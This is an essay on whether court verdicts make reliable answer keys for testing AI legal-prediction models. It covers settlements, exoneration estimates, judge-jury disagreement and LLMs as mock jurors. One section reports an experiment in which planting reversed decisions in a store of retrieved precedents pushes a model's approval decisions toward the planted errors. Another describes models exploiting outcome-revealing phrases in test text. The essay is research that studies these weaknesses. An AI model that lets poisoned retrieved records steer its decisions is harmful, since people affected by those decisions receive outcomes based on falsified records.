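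Klerman found the opposite pattern in private criminal prosecutions from thirteenth-century England. For a time, judges took jury verdicts even in cases that the parties had already settled. Juries found defendants guilty in 37 percent of settled cases and 82 percent of cases that had not settled. Since selection can skew the remaining cases in either direction, a test builder can't correct for it without some information about the settled cases.

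### Stiglitz's test

Priest and Klein's theory is about how uncertain each case looked beforehand. A win rate of 50 percent would not prove it right, because half of the cases could have been certain wins and the other half certain losses. Stiglitz therefore used the fairly well-calibrated probabilities from his Supreme Court forecasting model to check how many cases from October Term 2024 looked uncertain.

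The average predicted chance of reversal was about 65 percent. Most cases were in the middle of the range, and very few looked certain to go one way or the other. Stiglitz attributes the tilt toward reversal to the way the justices choose their cases, and concludes that the results largely support the theory. Criminal procedure cases had the lowest average chance of reversal, at 54 percent. This may be because a defendant facing prison will pursue a weak argument that a company would drop.

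The test is clever but has a serious weakness, because moderate probabilities may reflect the model's lack of information rather than real uncertainty about the outcome. A forecaster who knows nothing about individual cases can be perfectly calibrated by giving every case the average chance of reversal. Its forecasts would all be in the middle, even if the parties knew exactly who would win. The model was right every time it was at least 75 percent confident, which suggests that some of those cases may have been more certain than it estimated.

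The model also used the oral arguments, which take place long after the parties could first have settled. The test covers only 56 cases, and these could not be compared with settled ones. Stiglitz suggests making that comparison with a model that uses only information available for all appeals, which would be a much stronger test.

### An acquittal is not a finding of innocence

Even when a court reaches the merits, it decides what one side has proved, which can differ from what happened. Suppose the evidence makes each of 100 defendants 80 percent likely to be guilty. If 80 percent falls short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, juries should acquit all of them. The label "not guilty" would then be legally correct in all 100 cases but factually wrong in about 80.

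The chatbots' acquittal of Henry Justus has the same limit. If their confidence of 0.55 was a probability of guilt, they rated him more likely guilty than innocent, and giving the acquittal the moral label "did nothing wrong" would misstate even their own estimate. A conviction is a stronger statement about the facts than an acquittal, although courts sometimes convict innocent people.

Civil claims can fail for lack of proof too. Suppose a worker testifies that her manager promised her a bonus in a private conversation, and the manager denies it. If the judge finds them equally believable, the worker loses, because she had to show that her account was more likely than not. The label would be the same if the judge had found that she lied. A better question for a model is "Has she proved that he promised the bonus?", because that is what the judge decided.

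### Claim-level labels and separate classes

One way to improve labels is to make them more detailed. Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of about 19,000 UK Employment Tribunal cases, with outcomes for whole cases. But a worker can win on unpaid wages and lose on discrimination in the same case. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels each claim separately, producing 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. About 40 percent of the claims are wins, 49 percent are losses and 12 percent are "other", such as a claim that the tribunal allowed to proceed to another hearing.

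These labels specify which claim they cover but not why it ended. "Loss" includes claims that workers filed too late, withdrew or settled. A worker who accepted £20,000 to drop a claim counts as having lost it. "Win" includes cases in which the employer failed to respond in time. Markovich (2026), in *Scaling Justice*, an article promoting legal technology, says most tribunal claims that are dismissed fail because workers give up on a slow and complex process, not because the claims lack merit. If that is even roughly right, many of the losses are weak evidence of how the employer behaved.

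This may partly explain why people did poorly on the test. PhD students specializing in employment law read the same short summaries as the models and reached an F1 of about 0.51, while the best model reached 0.62. DeepSeek v3.1, a general-purpose model from 2025, scored 0.47 without examples and 0.54 with five. The facts of a dismissal rarely show whether the worker will settle, so a lawyer who correctly judges a claim to be strong will be marked wrong if the case settles.

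The best model may also have had help from the wording. Human reviewers found that the text gave away the outcome in about a quarter of the test claims, and most models scored higher on those. Watson and colleagues then had DeepSeek pick out three-word phrases that hinted at the result, such as "claimant failed to". It chose 200 of the 5,000 phrases that the best model used:

| Version of the model | F1 |
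|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 suspicious phrases | 56.1 |
| Trained on all, tested without the 200 | 60.9 |
| Trained and tested without the 200 | 61.6 |

A model that saw only the 200 phrases beat the PhD students. Watson and colleagues take the last row as evidence that models can still learn something useful once the giveaways are removed. That conclusion depends on the list having caught the giveaways, and the list is unreliable. On a sample of 30 phrases, DeepSeek's choices matched a law professor's only 53 percent of the time. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid wages. It may help the model because such claims often succeed, which a forecaster could legitimately know before the ruling. Other phrases that reveal the outcome may still be in the text.

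*LawLLM* (Shu, Demeter and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to sort American cases into plaintiff wins, defendant wins, settlements and dismissals, with an "unsure" option for unclear cases. This keeps a settlement from counting as a defeat. "Dismissal" is still too broad, because an American judge can dismiss a lawsuit because it was filed too late or because the conduct it alleges would be legal even if proven. Only the second reason concerns the merits. The training set also contains equal numbers of all four outcomes, so a model trained on it cannot learn how common settlements are.

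The tribunal project already has most of what a better answer key needs. Its experts chose among 11 detailed endings, including "failed on merits", "withdrawn" and "settled", and the researchers later merged these into three labels. A tester could score models only on the claims that succeeded or failed on the merits and report the rest separately. A few errors would remain, because the experts had instructions to choose "failed on merits" whenever a judgment gave no reason for a loss. The test would also still not cover the merits of claims that workers settled or abandoned.

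## How often do verdicts get the facts wrong?

A court can decide a case on the merits, apply the right standard of proof and still convict an innocent person. In 1998 a Minneapolis court convicted Sherman Townsend of burglary. No physical evidence tied him to the house, and the people inside could not identify him, but a man from the neighborhood said he was certain he had seen Townsend running away. According to *April 29; National Registry* (Levy, 2026), a blog post quoting a report on exonerations, Townsend later met the witness in prison, and the man said that he was the real burglar and had named Townsend to confuse the police. Minnesota pardoned Townsend in July 2025, but a test built from court rulings before then would have labeled his case "guilty".

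### Estimating errors that nobody has found

The number of known exonerations is not a reliable measure of how many convictions are false. U.S. Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia once cited an error rate of 0.027 percent, calculated by dividing known exonerations by all felony convictions. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) call this claim "silly" in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*. Nearly all the known exonerations were in murder and rape cases, while the felony convictions included car theft and drug possession. Most felony convictions also come from plea bargains, which hardly anyone reviews.

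A better estimate needs a group of convictions that people have checked closely for mistakes. Gross and colleagues chose the 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 through 2004. Courts review these cases repeatedly, and the prisoners usually have lawyers while they are on death row. Death sentences were less than 0.1 percent of prison sentences but accounted for about 12 percent of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012.

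Of the 7,482 prisoners sentenced to death, 117 were exonerated through proceedings that began before the end of 2004. That is only 1.6 percent, but many of the others had arrived on death row recently, and exonerations took about ten years on average. Courts had also moved more than a third of the prisoners to ordinary prison terms, after which the search for errors mostly stops. Prisoners who had left death row were exonerated at about one eighth the rate of those who remained.

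The researchers dealt with this by using survival analysis, a method from medicine for studies in which some patients leave early. Exoneration takes the place of death, and a prisoner who leaves death row for any other reason counts as having left the study. The calculation looks at each period separately and includes only the prisoners still on death row at the time:

share exonerated = 1 − (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

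Here *n* is the number of prisoners on death row in a period and *d* is the number exonerated. Imagine 100 prisoners, of whom 2 are exonerated in the first decade. Courts then resentence 48 others to life, and 1 of the remaining 50 is exonerated in the second decade. A simple count gives 3 percent. The formula gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4 percent, because it treats the resentenced prisoners as if they had stayed on death row with the same 1-in-50 chance of exoneration.

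For the real prisoners, the estimate was 4.1 percent after 21.4 years on death row, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.8 to 5.2 percent. Gross and colleagues think this is probably too low. Courts and governors are more willing to lift a death sentence when they doubt the prisoner's guilt, so the resentenced group probably contains more innocent people than those who stayed. The method also treats everyone still on death row after 21.4 years as guilty. Some exonerated prisoners may be guilty, but if one in ten were, the estimate would fall only to 3.7 percent.

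The estimate does not apply to other crimes. Police may pursue a murder case on weak evidence that would lead them to drop a burglary case, so the rate of wrongful convictions would be lower for burglary. The rate may be higher among people convicted of murder but not sentenced to death, because jurors with lingering doubts about guilt tend to choose life in prison.

### Old DNA samples and prisoners' own reports

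Virginia was able to check old convictions without waiting for prisoners to claim innocence, because a state forensic scientist had kept bits of evidence in her case files in the 1970s and 1980s, before DNA testing existed. The state later had that evidence tested. *Post-Conviction DNA Testing and Wrongful Conviction* (Roman, Walsh and colleagues, 2012) analyzed the results for more than 600 homicide and sexual assault convictions. The tests excluded the convicted man and supported his innocence in 8 percent of the sexual assault cases, or 15 percent if cases with inconclusive tests are left out.

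These rates are probably too high for recent convictions, since police can now test DNA before a trial. Also, a test that excludes the convicted man doesn't always prove him innocent, because the sample may have come from the victim's partner.

Loeffler, Hyatt and Ridgeway (2019), in *Measuring Self-Reported Wrongful Convictions Among Prisoners*, took the simpler approach of asking people entering Pennsylvania's state prisons whether they had been wrongly convicted. They estimated that about 6 percent of the convictions were wrongful, with rates ranging from 2 percent for drunk driving to 40 percent for rape. This study covers ordinary crimes and guilty pleas, which the other two mostly miss. Its weakness is that prisoners can lie or deceive themselves. A survey answer cannot shorten anyone's sentence, which removes one reason to lie. But a man may still deny a rape out of shame or because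 he wrongly believes the victim consented, so the 40 percent figure is hard to take at face value.

Assuming label noise of around 5 percent is reasonable for serious American convictions, but little more than a guess for the rest. The estimates are also of little use for cases like that of Henry Justus. DNA can show that police arrested the wrong man, but not whether a boy who was admittedly standing in a hallway meant to help with a robbery.

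### Known exonerations and their causes

The National Registry of Exonerations' *all graphs* page listed 3,754 American exonerations since 1989 as of 2025. Levy's *April 14* (2026) quotes the Registry's latest annual report, which lists 97 exonerations for 2025 as of April 6, 2026. That is the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013, but it will rise as the Registry learns of more cases, just as the count for 2024 has grown from 147 to 158.

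Exoneration totals depend heavily on where people look. In 2022, 99 exonerations came from drug cases in a single Illinois county, after investigators discovered that a Chicago police sergeant and his fellow officers had planted drugs and weapons on people. In Houston, officials found that scores of people had pleaded guilty to drug possession before laboratory tests showed that they had not been carrying illegal drugs. A label based on a guilty plea can therefore be wrong.

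MSUToday's *MSU professor's report reveals nearly 150 exonerations in 2024* (2025) gives the causes for 2024, and *European exonerations* gives them for 144 European cases. One case can have several causes:

| Cause | U.S., 2024 | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Perjury or false accusation | 72% | 33% |
| Official misconduct | 71% | 17% |
| False or misleading forensic evidence | 29% | 25% |
| Mistaken identification | 26% | 24% |
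| False confession | 15% | 35% |

In the 2025 American cases, the share with official misconduct was almost the same, at 72 percent, while the share with bad forensic evidence rose to 40 percent. In 31 of the 97 cases, no crime had occurred. For example, a death that looked like murder may have been an accident.

The table shows the causes only of errors that came to light. Mistaken identification may be more common among undiscovered errors, because an honest mistake by one eyewitness doesn't lead lawyers to other cases, while misconduct by one officer can lead them to dozens.

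### Why nobody counts false acquittals

Because the standard of proof is high, acquittals are probably wrong about the facts much more often than convictions. But mistaken acquittals are harder to discover, because a guilty person who was acquitted has good reason to keep quiet, while an innocent prisoner may spend decades looking for proof. American prosecutors also have little reason to keep investigating after an acquittal, since the Constitution's ban on double jeopardy generally prevents a second trial for the same crime.

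Few wrongful acquittals are confirmed, and confirming one tends to take unusual luck. In 1991, an English court formally acquitted Billy Dunlop of murdering Julie Hogg after two juries had failed to agree. He later confessed, and after Parliament relaxed the double jeopardy rule, he pleaded guilty in 2006.

False acquittals may still produce fewer wrong labels than false convictions. Suppose a test has 980 "guilty" labels and 20 "not guilty" ones. If 4 percent of the convictions are false, about 39 "guilty" labels are wrong, whereas false acquittals could produce at most 20 wrong labels. Some researchers have tried to estimate both kinds of error from how often judges and juries agree.

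### What wrong labels do to a score

Take a test that asks only whether the defendant committed the crime. Let *e* be the label noise and *a* the model's true accuracy. The model matches the label if both are right or if both are wrong. If the model's errors are independent of the court's, then

measured score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 5 percent of verdicts are wrong at random, a model that is right 95 percent of the time scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5 percent, and a perfect model scores 95 percent. Random errors like these are fairly harmless, because the better model still ranks higher and a tester who knows the error rate can calculate a model's true accuracy from its score.

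But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that reads the trial record sees the same false confession or mistaken identification that misled the court. Let *r* be the share of the court's mistakes that the model repeats. Then

measured score − true accuracy = e(2r − 1)

If a model repeats more than half of the court's mistakes, its score is higher than its true accuracy. For example, if 5 percent of verdicts are wrong and a model repeats all of those mistakes but gets everything else right, it scores 100 percent when its true accuracy is 95 percent. A perfect model scores only 95 percent, so the test ranks it lower.

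*r* is probably high. Duke University's Wilson Center for Science and Justice examined false confessions by people whom DNA later cleared, and nearly all contained details that prosecutors had argued only the real culprit could know. A model that treats such details as strong evidence of guilt is reasoning sensibly from an unreliable record. In *Confessions and Denials When Guilty and Innocent*, 24 forensic psychiatric patients reported falsely confessing at least once, and 15 of them said a conviction followed.

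Some records also lack evidence that would have helped the defense. According to Levy, officials had failed to give the defense such evidence in 55 of the 97 American cases from 2025. A model cannot find it by reading the record more carefully. The problem gets worse if the model reads only the court's own statement of facts, which may present a false confession as true.

A careful reader would doubt some false convictions. The case against Townsend rested on one stranger's word, and a skeptical model might well have acquitted him. Scoring the model against the verdict would then have counted its correct answer as an error.

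Tests of image recognition show that models can pick up systematic labeling errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3 percent of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong. They compared 34 models on the mislabeled images in one of these sets. The model that ranked first against the wrong labels fell to 29th after people corrected them, and the one that ranked last rose to first. On the full test, correcting the labels barely changed the ranking. Errors that models share with the labels may therefore have little effect on a test that contains few of them, but they could have a large effect on a test made up of disputed convictions.

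### Chinese datasets without innocent defendants

An answer key can also mislead by leaving out a possible answer. Chinese courts acquit fewer than one defendant in a thousand. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Guilt* that existing Chinese datasets for legal judgment prediction contain only guilty verdicts. A model trained on them learns to choose among charges, because "no crime" is never the right answer.

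To test the effect, the researchers took real cases from three datasets and had a language model rewrite half of them so that the defendant should go free. They based the changes on three questions that Chinese judges ask in order: whether the conduct fits the definition of the crime, whether something such as self-defense justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible for his actions. In one rewritten case, a man cuts down 3 cubic meters of trees without a license, although the crime requires at least 10. In another, a thief is under 16.

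DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese legal model from 2023, named the right charge in 61 percent of the guilty cases and recognized none of the innocent ones. Its overall accuracy was 31 percent, while a program that always answered "innocent" would have scored 50 percent.

After the researchers trained a small version of Qwen2, a general-purpose model from 2024, on the new cases to answer the three questions separately, its score rose from 30 to 87 percent. It scored 68 and 56 percent on cases from the two datasets it had not trained on. Part of the improvement may come from learning to spot the rewritten passages, since a model had written the changes in every innocent case.

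Some of the new labels also look wrong. The researchers labeled defendants innocent if they were deaf, mute or blind, but Chinese criminal law only allows courts to reduce or waive punishment for deaf-mute or blind offenders. The experiment's evidence about the old datasets is still convincing, because DISC-LawLLM also failed on the innocent cases unrelated to disability. Larger and newer models, which have been trained on other text about acquittals, probably do better.

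### Wrong outcomes in retrieved cases

A wrong label can affect new decisions if a system looks up similar past cases and shows them to a model. Yao, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (November 2026), using refunds, warranties and insurance claims but not criminal trials.

In one example, a customer wants a refund for a game after an update removed a feature that the store had advertised. He has played for three hours, which is too long for a guaranteed refund but leaves room for discretion. The researchers showed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash three very similar past requests and changed only the recorded decisions. When all three were denials, the model rejected the refund all six times. When all three were approvals, it granted the refund every time.

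Switching the decisions recorded for past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 42 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 33, across 65 close calls under the policies of nine companies and agencies. But when DeepSeek saw past requests without the decisions, it approved 26 points less often if those requests deserved approval than if they deserved denial, perhaps because the new request looked weak beside the stronger ones.

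The past cases in the main experiment were near-copies of the new request. When the researchers used cases resembling a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell to 9 points. Criminal cases are rarely near-copies of each other, so a wrong verdict in one may have a fairly small effect on a model's decision in another.

The researchers also built a store of past cases and reversed a quarter of the recorded decisions. Reversing decisions at random moved DeepSeek's decisions toward the errors by about 18 points, and targeting the cases that the search ranked highest moved them by 40. Most of this shift disappeared when the researchers had a model decide each past case again before showing it to DeepSeek, though that model introduced some errors of its own.

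That check works when someone has recorded the wrong decision next to accurate facts. It would probably be much worse at catching a false conviction, because the checking model would read the same false confession that persuaded the court.

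## Do juries and judges reach the same verdicts?

Wrongful acquittals are rarely discovered, but researchers can get some idea of how often verdicts are wrong in either direction from a second opinion on the same trial. The judge in a jury trial is well placed to give one because she hears the same witnesses as the jury and normally keeps her own view of the defendant's guilt to herself.

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 judges what verdict they would have given in 3,576 American criminal trials from the 1950s. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) partly repeated the study with 318 felony trials held in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, the Phoenix area, the Bronx and Washington, D.C.

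| | 1950s trials | 2000–2001 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both would convict | 64% | 62% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Both would acquit | 14% | 13% |

The table counts half of the hung juries, those that could not agree on a verdict, as convictions and half as acquittals. Judge and jury agreed in 78 percent of the older trials and 75 percent of the newer ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When they disagreed, the judge was usually harsher.

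If the judges' verdicts in the 1950s trials were used as test labels, the juries would score 78 percent despite having heard the whole trial, below the 83 percent for a program that always answered "guilty". F1 averaged over the two verdicts gives a more sensible ranking, with 0.71 for the juries and 0.45 for the program.

Agreement also varied from place to place. In the newer study, it was 88 percent in Los Angeles and 89 percent in the Phoenix area, but only 66 percent in the Bronx and 64 percent in Washington. In the Phoenix area the juries were, if anything, slightly harsher than the judges. Eisenberg and colleagues warn against reading too much into these comparisons, because lawyers who expect lenient juries will plea-bargain different cases than lawyers who expect harsh ones. The judges' verdicts were also hypothetical, so a judge who ticked "guilty" on a form might have hesitated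 if her answer had sent someone to prison.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Nobody in either study knew which defendants were really guilty. The agreement rate still limits how accurate the verdicts can be, just as it does for two judges who disagree. If each case has one right answer, a judge and jury who disagree in 22 percent of trials must be wrong at least 11 percent of the time on average, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 89 percent. They can also be wrong together, which lowers it further:

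average accuracy = 89% − share of trials in which both are wrong

Spencer (2007), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, offers a way to estimate accuracy without knowing that share. If judge and jury are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = ½ × (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))

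For 78 percent agreement, *p* is about 87 percent, and both are wrong in about 1.6 percent of trials. The equation has another solution, 13 percent, in which judges and juries agree because both are usually wrong. The agreement rate alone cannot rule this out, so we have to assume that verdicts are right more than half the time.

Spencer leaves out hung juries, which raises agreement in the 1950s trials to 80 percent and estimated accuracy to 89 percent. The 89 percent figure matches the limit above only by coincidence. Estimated accuracy for the newer trials is 87 percent.

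These estimates are probably too high, because the judge and jury hear the same evidence, and a convincing false confession can mislead both. If they agreed in 78 of every 100 trials but were both wrong in 8 of those, their average accuracy would be 81 percent. Spencer calculated that if shared evidence adds 6.5 percentage points to the agreement rate, the jury's estimated accuracy in the 1950s trials falls from 89 to 84 percent.

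The newer study also asked judges and jurors how strong the evidence was. With those ratings, Spencer could estimate the two kinds of error separately. His preferred model implies roughly these numbers of mistakes per 100 trials:

| | Jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Convicts a defendant who should go free | 7 | 10 |
| Acquits a defendant who should be convicted | 10 | 1 |

On these figures, the jury is right about 83 percent of the time and the judge about 88 percent. The jury's advantage in acquitting defendants who should go free could easily be due to chance, since the model is based on only 271 trials.

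The model also implies that about 10 percent of the juries' convictions were wrong, more than twice the 4.1 percent that Gross and colleagues estimated for death sentences. But the two figures measure different things, because Gross and colleagues counted exonerations, while Spencer's model uses patterns in the verdicts and ratings to infer who should go free. The model cannot distinguish an innocent defendant from a guilty one whose prosecutor had too little proof, so some of the "wrong" convictions may be of people who did commit the crime.

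### Whose verdict should be the label?

In the 1950s trials, judges agreed with about 96 percent of the juries' convictions but only 42 percent of their acquittals. If a judge's agreement is evidence that a verdict is correct, a jury's "guilty" is a much more reliable label than its "not guilty". How much the disagreement over acquittals should worry a test builder depends on why the judges disagreed.

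The best-supported explanation for the disagreement is that juries demand stronger proof than judges do. Eisenberg and colleagues looked at trials in which the jurors themselves rated the evidence as middling. Judges would have convicted 37 defendants whom those juries acquitted, and acquitted 10 whom the juries convicted. Judges and juries agreed about as often in legally complex cases as in simple ones, so confusion among jurors probably didn't cause most of the disagreement. Kalven and Zeisel had also concluded that juries understood the evidence.

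However, jurors report a lower threshold for conviction than judges do. In a 1971 study by Simon and Mahan, judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at an 89 percent probability of guilt on average, and jurors put it at 79 percent. If everyone followed those numbers, juries would convict more often than judges. I trust the real verdicts more than the survey, which included only 25 jurors.

Courts have declined to define reasonable doubt as a number. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes *McCullough v. State* (1983), in which a Nevada trial judge told jurors that reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The state's supreme court reversed, holding that the concept is "inherently qualitative". A model that acquits at an 80 percent probability of guilt therefore breaks no official rule. A tester should ask for the model's probability as well as its verdict,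 and record whether a judge or a jury supplied the label. Otherwise, a model that assesses the evidence as the jury did but applies a different threshold for conviction will appear to have misread the case.

Some disagreements arise because the judge knows more than the jury. For example, she may have read a confession that she kept from the jury because the police obtained it illegally. Kalven and Zeisel thought such facts were a minor cause of disagreement, but they matter a great deal when verdicts are used to test a model. If the model's case file includes the confession, the jury's acquittal is a poor label because the jury decided on different evidence. The label should come from a judge or jury that saw the same evidence as the model.

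Jurors also consider values that the law leaves out. Kalven and Zeisel attributed part of the disagreement between judges and juries to jurors' feelings about the defendant and their dislike of particular laws. Farrell and Givelber (2010), in *Liberation Reconsidered*, describe Kalven and Zeisel's theory that close evidence "liberates" a jury from the law to act on such values. Acting on them in a close case is milder than jury nullification, because the evidence leaves room for doubt.

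The judge's verdict is the better label in these cases for a test of what the law requires. The case for using the jury's verdict is stronger in a moral test, because a dozen ordinary people who have listened for days and still refuse to convict may have noticed something unjust about the prosecution. But a jury's values can be terrible. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted two men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old, and the men admitted the killing to a magazine a few months later. Juries give no reasons, so the label "not guilty" looks the same whether the jurors had honest doubts, showed mercy or approved of the crime.

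When a builder can get both verdicts, the most defensible answer key uses only the trials on which judge and jury agree, though it will still contain any mistakes they share. The real case behind the North Carolina mock trial has only the judge's verdict. A human jury might well have acquitted the boy too, since the 1950s juries acquitted 23 percent of the defendants the judge would have convicted.

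### Language models as mock jurors

Psychologists often study juries by giving volunteers a written trial and changing one detail at a time. In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) repeated one of these experiments with three 2024 models, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The original participants were 752 university students, according to *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?*.

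Each model read an eight-page transcript of a fictional sexual assault trial. The defendant was Black or White, a landscaper or a dentist, and had one accuser or five. The accuser had waited 5, 20 or 35 years to report the crime. Each model judged all 24 versions 32 times, for a total of 2,304 responses. Each response included a probability of guilt and a verdict.

The models' average probability of guilt was about 64 percent, compared with 59 percent for the students. Yet the models convicted only 21 percent of the time, while the students convicted 49 percent of the time. The models apparently used a higher threshold for conviction. If both sets of probabilities followed bell curves, these conviction rates would imply cutoffs of roughly 60 percent for the students and 74 percent for the models. Both are well below the 89 percent that judges named in 1971.

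The models' answers also varied much less than the students'. The standard deviation of the students' probabilities was between 22 and 32 points, depending on the version of the case, compared with 11.8 for o1, 9.6 for GPT-4o and 2.7 for Claude. Sun and colleagues count this as greater consistency, but the comparison favors the models. The students' answers came from hundreds of different people, while the models' answers came from asking the same three systems repeatedly. The researchers also ran Claude at a lower temperature, which makes a model's answers less random. Claude was consistent partly because it gave a probability near 62 percent almost regardless of the details of the case, and the regression results imply that it hardly ever convicted.

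Several details shifted the verdicts:

- The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.6 times as high for White defendants as for Black ones. The students had shown the same bias. The models also rated the White defendant as a more typical sex offender, which statistically explained part of the difference.
- The odds were 1.25 times as high for the dentist as for the landscaper.
- Five accusers raised the odds 18-fold compared with one.
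- A 5-year delay raised the odds 1.6-fold compared with a 35-year delay. Delay had no clear effect on the students.

Sun and colleagues treat all of these as biases. That is right for race and occupation, but much less clear for the rest. Courts often exclude other accusations because jurors may give them too much weight, but five independent accounts of similar assaults are real evidence. Memories also fade over 35 years. The experiment cannot show how much weight these facts deserved, or whether the models or the students were more accurate, because a fictional trial has no true verdict.

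Tests of newer models have asked whether they can stand in for human jurors. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, had about 1,200 American adults rate, from 0 to 10, how far an accomplice's confession incriminated a defendant. They then asked three models from 2025 to predict each person's rating from that person's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education. (When the researchers had earlier let models invent their own jurors, one produced Michael Scott, the manager in the sitcom *The Office*.)

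GPT-4.1's predictions were off by 2.5 points on average, Gemini 2.5's by 2.9 and Claude Sonnet 4's by 3.4. A program that ignored the personal details and always gave the average human rating would have been off by only 2.0 points, less than any of the three models. Claude's ratings were 2.3 points too low on average, so a lawyer who relied on them would have underestimated the damage the confession could do. Harrington and Stillwell report better accuracy after training an open model on the human ratings.

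In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 500 invented criminal cases. Each model played jurors with different backgrounds and politics, and decided each case with and without a personal statement from the defendant. The statement left the severity of the verdict unchanged 68 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the model. With Claude Opus 4.6, it made the verdict harsher in 14 percent of decisions and milder in 8 percent. Some simulated jurors took remorse as an admission of guilt.

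Simulated conservatives were harsher than simulated liberals, and the simulated jurors tended to be more lenient toward defendants with backgrounds like their own. Wu points out that studies of human jurors have found similar patterns. But the prompts stated each juror's politics, so the models may have been reproducing a partly true stereotype. Wu had no real verdicts to compare with the simulated ones.

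Real juries must deliberate, but none of these simulated jurors did. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) had groups of models reenact the jury room of the film *12 Angry Men*. The most common result was a hung jury, because the lone dissenter did not persuade the other jurors. Of the models tested, only Llama 4 Scout ever produced a verdict. Human juries hung in 5.5 percent of the 1950s trials and 8.8 percent of the newer ones, so on this evidence models are much worse than people at persuading each other.

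## Can ordinary people's judgments of reasonableness, consent and causation serve as the key?

At Bill Cosby's second trial for sexually assaulting Andrea Constand, the jurors asked the judge for the legal definition of consent. He didn't give one and told them that they would decide what the word meant. Their verdict doesn't show what they took it to mean. A survey can come closer to showing how people understand consent, because researchers can describe the same short case to hundreds of people, change one detail for half of them, and compare the answers.

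Research of this kind, known as experimental jurisprudence, uses experiments to explore concepts that matter in law (Knobe and Shapiro, 2021, *Proximate Cause Explained*). Legal philosophers often appeal to intuitions that "we all" share, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* notes that it is worth checking whether people do share them. Test builders could use the surveys as another answer key, with the majority view as the label.

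Ordinary people's judgments are most plausible as a key for concepts that the law borrows from everyday life. Negligence law requires people to take the care that a "reasonable person" would take. Consent separates a guest from a trespasser and, as Pozen and Levinson (2026) point out, an enforceable contract from a nonbinding promise. *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect*, by Güver and Kneer, reports that courts tend to rely on the common understanding of causation and often refuse to explain the term to juries.

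### Reasonable conduct

Legal theorists disagree about whether "reasonable" means what people usually do or what they ought to do. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested this by asking 217 Americans about 13 quantities that matter in law. One group estimated the average, another the ideal and a third the reasonable amount. A fourth group estimated the "legally reasonable" amount after reading about how jurors use the term. These are some of the mean answers:

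| | Average | Ideal | Legally reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Weeks of delay on a building project | 13.6 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Interest rate on a loan (%) | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Hours of notice before a landlord enters | 28.1 | 35.5 | 30.9 |
| Chance that a polluter pollutes again (%) | 54.4 | 32.4 | 58.5 |

The legally reasonable amount fell between the other two for 11 of the 13 quantities, though not for the polluter. Tobia concludes that people combine what is normal with what is good. The result is weaker evidence about individuals than about groups, because each person answered only one version. The mean would also fall in the middle if some people took "reasonable" to mean typical and others took it to mean ideal.

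A well-known alternative comes from Judge Learned Hand, who proposed in 1947 that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the size of the loss. A $50 guardrail that would prevent a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 injury passes this test, because the expected loss is $100.

Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, asked 99 people to judge accidents in which someone had skipped a precaution. The descriptions varied in whether the precaution was worth its cost and whether 90 percent or 10 percent of people took it. On a 21-point scale, negligence ratings were 5.0 points higher when the precaution was common than when it was rare. They were only 1.1 points higher when it was worth its cost than when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. Tobia (2026) reviews the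 later studies in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* and also concludes that they count against the view that people intuitively weigh costs and benefits.

### Consent obtained by a lie

In law, fraud usually defeats consent. Someone who gets into a house by posing as a meter reader is a trespasser, even though the owner opened the door. *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020), however, found that large majorities of American respondents thought deceived people had validly consented to something they would have refused if they had known the truth. This held in more than two dozen scenarios, including surgery, police searches and sex. Respondents did think that threats and incapacity undermine consent.

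People think some lies undermine consent more than others, even when those lies matter less to the person deceived. In one experiment, a customer buys a product only to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the product to charity. In one version the clerk lies about what the product is, passing off a camera as a bicycle, and in the other the clerk lies about the points. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer (6.3 out of 7, against 5.5 for the lie about the product), yet they thought the customer had consented more in that version (4.7 against 3.7).

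Sommers argues that a lie undermines consent when it concerns the essence of what someone agreed to. This would be circular if asking about consent were the only way to identify the essence. In *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) therefore tried two tests based on how people describe actions. Only one predicted judgments of consent.

### Causes and broken rules

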